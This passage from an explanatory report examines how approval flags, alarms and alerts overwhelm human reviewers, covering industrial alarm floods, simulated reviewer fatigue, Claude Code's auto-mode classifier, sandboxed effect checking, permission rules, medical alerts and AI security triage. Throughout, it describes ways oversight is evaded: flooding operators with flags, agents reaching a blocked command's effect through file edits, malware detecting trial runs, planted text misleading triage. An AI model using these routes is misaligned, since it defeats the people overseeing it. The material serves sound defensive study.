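| Share with medium priority | about 15% | over 25% |
| Share with low priority | about 80% | under 50% |

An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage. In an example from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), a flood starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The lower threshold for ending a flood keeps a rate that hovers around ten from being counted as many separate floods. At Milford Haven, the rate was about 25 times the level at which a flood begins, or 12 times if the two operators had shared the alarms equally.

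The engineering company ABB cites a limit from EEMUA 191 of less than one alarm every ten minutes on average during steady operation. That is fewer than 144 a day, half of what Emerson's target allows. ABB also cites a limit of fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset, when operators most need to think.

The limits on floods are necessary because a plant could meet the daily target with 140 alarms in one half-hour and almost none afterwards. But these limits are averages too. A plant that spends 1% of its time in flood has about 100 minutes of flooding a week. Eleven minutes like those at Milford Haven would use only about a tenth of that, so a plant could meet the target in the same week as a disaster. The size of the worst flood therefore needs a separate measure.

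A chattering alarm switches on and off repeatedly, often because a reading hovers around its limit, and a fleeting alarm clears before the operator can act. Either can make up most of the alarm count while providing almost no useful information. A standing alarm, also called stale, stays active for a long time, so it takes up space on the display and can make a new problem harder to spot. The equivalents for an AI agent would be a question it keeps repeating and an approval request that nobody has answered since yesterday.

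Priorities help operators choose what to look at first in an alarm flood, but only if few alarms have the highest priority. If 5% of the 275 alarms at Milford Haven had been given the highest priority, operators would have had about 14 to consider first, compared with more than 80 if 30% had been.

There is little public evidence on whether plants meet these targets. In an engineering thesis on two companies, Hills found that they gave alarms high priority five to six times as often as the standards recommend. If the recommended share is the usual 5%, their share was 25–30%, well above the level that calls for action. Hills also found that very frequent alarms distorted the performance figures, so a plant may have to fix those alarms before it can judge the rest. Another thesis, by Snelgar, examined a site that had never managed its alarms systematically and found improvements that could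 cut the alarm rate by 40%, mostly by addressing the alarms that contributed most to it. Three sites or companies can't represent an industry, and those that let a student study their alarms may have known they had a problem.

The targets are also hard to transfer to AI systems, because the right rate depends on how long a response takes. An operator who can answer in a few seconds could easily handle one flag every ten minutes, but a developer who needs ten minutes to read a script would have no time for anything else, and the queue would keep growing.

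### When more flags make review worse

The queue model assumes that the operator's last decision of the day is as good as the first. Turan assumes instead that an operator is reliable up to a certain number of flags and then gets worse. The operator's reliability, meaning the chance of stopping a dangerous action, is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where ℓ is the number of flags the operator has received so far and C is the operator's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the operator catches every dangerous action among the first 25 flags. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further flag, to 90% at the 30th and 50% at the 50th. From the 65th flag onwards, it stays at 20%.

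Turan applied this formula to the 125 coding-agent actions with disputed risk ratings from the discussion of reviewers' agreement. The set contains 42 safe actions, 52 that need approval and 31 that the system should block. It is deliberately difficult, with 54 ambiguous actions, such as installing a software package; 23 disguised or adversarial ones, such as a deletion command hidden in encoded text; and 12 that look alarming but are harmless.

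In Turan's study, a language model gave each action a risk score, and the system escalated actions above a threshold to a simulated operator. When the threshold was lower, the system let fewer dangerous actions through without review, but the extra escalations tired the operator, who then approved more of the dangerous actions that were escalated. Turan varied the threshold to find the escalation rate at which the fewest dangerous actions got through in total.

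| Operator's capacity, in flags | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through if the system escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything let through 13 to 17 percentage points more of the dangerous actions than escalating at the best rate. When operators could handle 25 escalations, about 47 of the 83 dangerous actions got through instead of 35. Capacity mattered more than the threshold. Raising capacity from 10 to 50 cut the share of dangerous actions let through by 34 percentage points, with the best threshold used at each capacity.

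This result follows from the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed and did not measure. The reviewers were simulated. If they stayed 100% reliable however many flags arrived, escalating everything would let nothing through. Turan acknowledges this and presents the result as a reason to run a study with people.

An extra flag can do more harm than good if the operator's reliability falls steeply enough. While reliability is falling, each additional flag lowers the chance of catching any later dangerous action by two percentage points. If 20 dangerous flags are still to come, one more flag means the operator will catch 0.4 fewer of them on average. Even if the operator were certain to judge the extra flag correctly, raising it would be worthwhile only if the action were at least 40% likely to be dangerous. If reliability fell by 0.2 percentage points per flag instead, the threshold would be 4%.

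Turan's simulated operator starts out perfect, but Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The simulated operator also never recovers, although a real one could take a break. Part of the reported 57% seems to come from where the dangerous actions happened to fall in the list. If they had been spread evenly, the formula implies that full escalation at a capacity of 25 would have let through about 52%.

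Neither 64% nor 72% is a suitable target, because two-thirds of the actions in the set are dangerous and even a perfect system would escalate 66% of all actions. In ordinary use, perhaps one action in 200 is dangerous, so the best rate would almost certainly be far lower. Turan's more useful finding is that the best threshold depends on the operator's workload, so an evaluation that assumes a perfect reviewer can lead to too many flags. With Turan's costs and a perfect reviewer, the lowest-cost policy on the same actions was to escalate almost everything.

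Overload is a security concern as well as a design problem, because someone could deliberately flood operators with flags to get a dangerous action past them.

### Sharing out limited attention

Turan credits two earlier methods with the main ideas in the model. Both extend learning to defer, in which a system learns which cases to pass to a person. DeCCaF assumes that each expert has a fixed error rate, limits how many cases each can take, and accounts for some errors being worse than others. FALCON instead uses fatigue curves based on psychological research, so an expert's accuracy changes with the work they have already done.

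An invented example shows what a limit on cases changes. Three flags compete for an operator who has time for two and never errs.

| Case | Chance that the agent is wrong | Cost of a mistake, in flags | Expected loss if the agent acts, in flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 4 | 1.2 |
| B | 10% | 50 | 5.0 |
| C | 20% | 10 | 2.0 |

Under the basic threshold rule, the agent should ask about all three cases, because each expected loss exceeds the cost of one flag. If the operator can handle only two flags, the agent should ask about B and C, even though it is least sure about A. Ranking the cases by confidence alone would use one of the two flags on A instead of on B or C.

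If an operator's error rate is fixed, they might as well spend any spare time on another worthwhile flag, unless a more important one is likely to arrive soon. If reviewing flags tires the operator, it can be right to leave them idle, because reviewing a flag now could make them more likely to miss something serious an hour later. The threshold for a fallible operator also falls during the shift as they make more errors, but it accounts only for the current error rate and ignores how each flag affects the review of later ones.

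A team can find out which assumption fits its operators by planting test requests at random points in their shifts and comparing catch rates after light and heavy workloads. If the rate stays level up to some number of flags, a cap on flags is enough. If it falls from the first hour, the team needs a threshold that adjusts for workload. Testing again after a break would show how quickly operators recover, which Turan's formula leaves out.

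## Reducing unnecessary flags without missing real ones

Operators who fall behind need fewer flags. Any team can reduce the number by switching some off, so a drop in volume is not evidence that a remedy works. The team should report how many flags the remedy removed, how many of those were warranted, and how much harm changed afterwards.

In the example of 10,000 cases, the first system raised 585 flags, of which 90 were warranted. Suppose its operators act on half of the warranted flags and prevent harm each time. Three hypothetical remedies each remove 400 flags.

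| | Flags removed | Warranted flags lost | Warranted flags acted on | Cases of harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0 | 50% of 90 | 45 |
| Remedy A | 400 | 2 | 70% of 88 | 62 |
| Remedy B | 400 | 30 | 70% of 60 | 42 |
| Remedy C | 400 | 2 | 50% of 88 | 44 |

Remedy B makes operators more attentive but prevents less harm than doing nothing, because it removes 30 flags that mattered. Remedy C loses almost no warranted flags but doesn't help either, presumably because operators were ignoring flags for some reason other than their number.

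A team can count the warranted flags lost by keeping the old rule running silently and having reviewers judge a sample of the flags that operators no longer see. To measure the change in harm, the team needs a comparison group, ideally randomly chosen operators who keep the old system.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) describes a simulation in which an attempt to reduce unnecessary flags also removed too many warranted ones. Simulated reviewers became more likely to approve with each prompt in a ten-task session. When the policy was to ask only about amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions, and 25 of those 31 percentage points came from actions that the policy no longer asked about. Reviewers could not have stopped those attacks, however attentive they were, because they never saw a prompt. The ranking of policies depended on how fast the reviewers were assumed to tire.

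### Auto mode's second look

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval requests with an automated check. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it is now the default on every plan for sessions in the terminal or VS Code.

Auto mode allows file reads and searches without a check, as well as edits to files inside the project, which developers can inspect and undo later. It sends nearly everything else, including shell commands and web requests, to the classifier.

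The classifier checks an action up to twice. In the first check, it gives a one-word answer and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the answer is to allow, the action runs. If it is to block, the classifier checks the same material again, reasoning step by step before giving a final answer. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from it because they might persuade it to allow something dangerous, and hides the contents of files and web pages because they might contain an attacker's instructions.

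| | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real overreach missed (of 52) | Synthetic data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First look only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both looks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second look removes about 810 of the 850 mistaken blocks. It can only release actions that the first look stopped, so it cannot lower the miss rate. The miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%, but the size of that increase is uncertain because it amounts to only five or six actions, and the 17% has a plausible range of about 9% to 30%. The synthetic leaks are better evidence of the effect's size, because there are 1,000 of them and their miss rate roughly tripled.

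The 52 cases may also be easier than average. They came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they exclude any overreach that nobody noticed.

If an agent attempts 50 dangerous actions for every 10,000 harmless ones, the second look lets through about five more dangerous actions but makes 810 fewer mistaken blocks. This reduces total harm if a dangerous action does less than about 160 times as much harm as a mistaken block. A single mistaken block does very little harm because the agent usually finds another route, which would favour a stricter filter.

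The system returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, or ends the run if no user is present. An agent that took 250 harmless actions would be blocked about 21 times on average with the first check alone, and once with both checks.

A count of blocks does not measure how many were correct. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included a block, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions with only 26 actions each would include a block even if every action were harmless.

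### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic's main evidence on harm comes from sessions in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage at least as bad as deleting rows from a company's live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode and 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity.

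It is plausible that serious harm is less common in auto mode, given that paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands planted among their prompts. The size of the gap is much less certain, because both percentages cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems had flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would have occurred in 63 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 72 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, making it more common in auto mode. Anthropic doesn't publish the share of sessions flagged in each mode.

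Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves, so the manual sessions may have involved riskier work. But people may also leave an agent running for longer in auto mode. That gives each session more chances to go wrong and would make auto mode look worse than it is. Anthropic could settle the question by randomly assigning new users to a mode and counting serious harm across all their sessions.

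Anthropic also had the safety company Apollo Research attack the classifier, then gave it more information about the code it protects. The classifier's miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic doesn't say whether the improved classifier also blocked more harmless actions, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from better judgment rather than greater strictness.

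### Ambiguous requests

Auto mode did far worse on AmPermBench, a stress test from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). Its 128 requests, for jobs such as cleaning up branches or restarting a service, always have a clear goal, but the exact target, the extent of the change or the level of risk may be unclear. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised (95% interval 74% to 87%).

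Combining the paper's error rates with the raw counts in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* shows where the misses came from. Of 142 unauthorised actions, auto mode blocked 27. Another 51 were edits to project files, which never reach the classifier. Agents often made these edits when the usual command was unavailable, and the edits had the same effect as the command. The remaining 64 reached the classifier, which allowed them.

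The classifier blocked 30% of the unauthorised actions it saw and 32% of the authorised ones, so on these tasks it did no better than blocking three actions in ten at random.

Ji and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases, so their 81% miss rate can't be generalised to everyday work, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since the test in April 2026. The result fits Anthropic's finding that the classifier mostly recognises danger but misjudges whether the user consented. When a request is vague, the transcript may not show what the user consented to. The agent should ask the user which branches to delete, since either blocking or allowing the deletion would be a guess.

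### Judging effects instead of commands

In other cases, the missing information is in the code that a command runs. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and records the effects. A language model then compares a short report of those effects with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

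Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command. The same model judged the commands with different amounts of information.

| What the model saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
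| Also a prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Also the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

With no approver, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Adding the observed effects reduced both missed harms and unnecessary flags, which moving a threshold can't do. Adding predicted effects prevented about as much harm but left the model's confidence too low for it to release the harmless versions of the tasks.

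When Wu and colleagues replaced auto mode's classifier in Claude Code with Caper, harm on these 102 tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. On a broader set of 682 tasks, it fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. The smaller improvement is probably the better guide to ordinary use, because the danger in the 102 tasks is hidden exactly where Caper looks for it. Both systems used an OpenAI model as the judge and a Chinese open model as the agent, so auto mode's results with Anthropic's models could differ.

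Caper can undo a deleted file but not a sent email, so it has to cut off the network during the trial run. A malicious program could also detect the trial run and do nothing harmful until it ends.

### Rules written in advance

Users can avoid some prompts by making decisions before the agent starts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the day's tasks, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass.

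One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the ten actions that a model had escalated, which included all seven cases of overreach. The third group set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model escalates some | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
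| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Share of overreach prompts that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for each action did (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The difference between the rules and the model's escalations was smaller and less certain.

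The rules suppressed few warranted flags. Across the group, "allow" rules let 15 of 245 overreach actions run without a prompt, while "never" rules blocked 31. The other 199 triggered prompts, because participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Participants approved 133 of these prompts. If they had approved them at the same rate as the people who judged every action, the group would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, slightly more than those people did.

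The study can't show why people who wrote rules approved so many prompts. Those inclined to refuse may have written "never" rules, leaving more permissive people to answer the prompts. But that would only have turned refusals into automatic blocks, without reducing the total amount of overreach blocked. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. They felt about as much in control as the other groups did.

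Approval of each action worked much better here than in Anthropic's experiment, where testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Yan's conditions made refusal easier in several ways:

- Seven of the 18 actions were overreach, so participants often had a reason to refuse. A developer may see hundreds of harmless requests in a row.
- The prompts said in plain language what would happen, such as adding $12 of travel insurance, so nobody had to interpret a command.
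- The whole study took about 11 minutes, with no other work competing for attention.
- Participants had just answered eight questions about what they would let an assistant do.

With longer use, people who had to approve every action would probably become less careful, so a design with fewer prompts might compare better. The outcome also measures departures from the assigned task, which are not always harmful. For example, 30 of the 34 people who judged every action approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and many users would welcome such a call.

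A rule reduces the burden on users only if it lets the system decide without asking them. Every attempt to read private information in the study was overreach, so a "never" rule would have stopped all of it without interfering with the day's tasks, but only ten of the 35 participants chose one. Yan suggests narrower rules that the system proposes and the user confirms, such as allowing messages to one familiar recipient but still asking about new ones. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends letting users reject a whole approach as well as a single action, which could save them from answering a new prompt for each variation the agent tries.

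### Showing what an action would complete

An approval request can look harmless because the danger comes from earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, but the file contains data the user said not to send.

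Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers evenly among four approval screens. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The most developed screen quoted the user's original instruction and stated the combined effect of the earlier steps and the pending action, with links to the evidence.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median seconds per decision |
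|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 |
| Details, user's instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The comparison between the last two screens, which isolates the effect of organising those facts, was inconclusive. The adjusted rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the consequence screen, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the danger depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen.

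Better screens also take longer to read. Suppose 50 of 10,000 requests are unsafe and people respond as they did in the study. With the consequence screen, people would stop about 15 more unsafe requests than with the short description, but they would also refuse about 580 more legitimate ones and spend roughly 47 more hours reading. With so few unsafe requests, they would probably also stop reading carefully. The screen is therefore better suited to the few requests that remain after an automatic filter than to every action an agent takes.

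The software that produced the consequence statements could serve as that filter. In a separate test, it blocked actions it judged unsafe or could not assess. With one agent, this cut the number of runs in which an unsafe action took effect from 52 to 6 out of 120, while the number of legitimate tasks completed fell from 104 to 100. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the cases the software can't assess to a person, along with a statement of what evidence is missing.

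### Tuning medical alerts

The simplest way to reduce unnecessary alerts in medicine is to remove whole types of them. *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* describes removing two types, one for powerful drugs and one for multiple prescriptions. This cut about 13,000 alerts a month without significantly changing what doctors prescribed. Doctors had probably been ignoring many of these alerts, since 55% of those surveyed admitted dismissing alerts unread. But if the alerts had been preventing a few errors a month, removing them would hardly change overall prescribing figures, so the result does not show that every removed alert was unnecessary.

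A more selective method uses what hospitals already know about a patient. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, examined 101,492 allergy alerts from one Alabama hospital in 2023. Clinicians overrode 98.9% of them. In 70% of the alerts, the patient had received the same drug before, and in 52% they had received it after the allergy was recorded. Masud and colleagues conclude that the hospital might be able to suppress 52% to 70% of its allergy alerts safely, but they did not test this.

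The upper figure looks unsafe because it includes patients who had received the drug only before their allergy was recorded, and that earlier dose may have caused the reaction. The lower figure is easier to defend, but the hospital would still need to check that those patients tolerated the drug.

Clinicians accepted 1,074 alerts, and 718 of those were for patients who had received the drug before. Suppressing all alerts for such patients would therefore have removed 70% of all alerts and 67% of the accepted ones, hardly better than deleting alerts at random. Some of the accepted alerts may have been unnecessary, so reviewers should check a sample of them before the hospital turns off any alerts.

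Hospitals can also sort alerts into tiers so that only the most serious interrupt a doctor, or use software that learns which alerts each doctor dismisses. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that both were feasible in single-site studies. But if doctors dismiss good alerts, as they did with most of the kidney alerts studied by Nanji and colleagues, software that learns from dismissals could hide alerts that doctors need.

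Some alerts need repair. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) set out to find and correct faulty alerts while keeping those that improve care.

Few studies of prescribing alerts measure what happens to patients. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies, of which 58 found better prescribing. Only 11 reported patient outcomes, and seven of those found a benefit. Ten of the 13 randomised trials reported no patient outcomes. Studies with weaker designs were more likely to find better prescribing (89%, compared with 62% of the randomised trials).

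One of those trials shows the danger of making an alert too forceful. The alert almost completely prevented doctors from ordering an antibiotic together with the blood thinner warfarin. Some patients got a necessary antibiotic late, and others stopped receiving warfarin by mistake. The researchers ended the trial early.

The best evidence that a hospital can show fewer alerts and help patients comes from a trial by Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care*. Doctors saw only alerts about the drug interactions that mattered most in intensive care. Units switched to these tailored alerts at different times, in random order, so the researchers could compare units before and after the change. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* summarises the results for 9,887 patients. The number of high-risk drug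 combinations given to patients fell by 12–14%, staff properly monitored more of the remaining ones, and patients spent less time in intensive care.

Shorter stays are much better evidence than a lower override rate, although they don't directly show that fewer drug combinations injured patients. The trial also tested alerts carefully selected for one setting, so it doesn't support removing alerts just because doctors often override them.

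### AI that closes security alerts

Security teams use AI systems to investigate alerts about possible cyberattacks and close those that look harmless before an analyst sees them. Suppose a company gets 10,000 alerts a week, 20 of them from real attacks. The AI system closes 9,500 and passes on 500, including 18 of the 20. It has removed 95% of the alerts but missed 10% of the warranted ones.

A supplier might instead report how often the system agrees with analysts' past decisions. That figure has the same weakness as overall accuracy, since a system that closed every alert would agree with a perfect analyst 99.8% of the time. An independent evaluation should report the share of real attacks that the system closed, and use attacks that the supplier has not seen.

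After the system goes live, analysts can recheck a random sample of the alerts it closed without flagging. But real attacks are so rare that analysts who recheck 300 alerts a week would expect to find only about three of the roughly 100 attacks missed each year.

The company can estimate the miss rate sooner by simulating attacks. If it stages 100 harmless imitations and the AI system closes the alerts from ten of them, the system's miss rate for attacks of that kind is probably between 5% and 17%. But real attackers may use methods that the imitations don't cover. They may also plant text in the records that the AI system reads, so that it classifies their activity as routine.

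The company can also reopen closed alerts automatically when new evidence involves the same computer or account, since one attack often sets off several alerts. Whoever rechecks an alert should see the original evidence before the AI system's explanation, which might otherwise sway their judgment.

Rechecks also have to happen soon enough to help. If analysts recheck closed alerts only once a week, an attacker could have up to seven days inside the network before anyone responds. The company should therefore record how long each recovered alert stayed closed, and count the alert as a missed escalation if the attacker had already taken the data.
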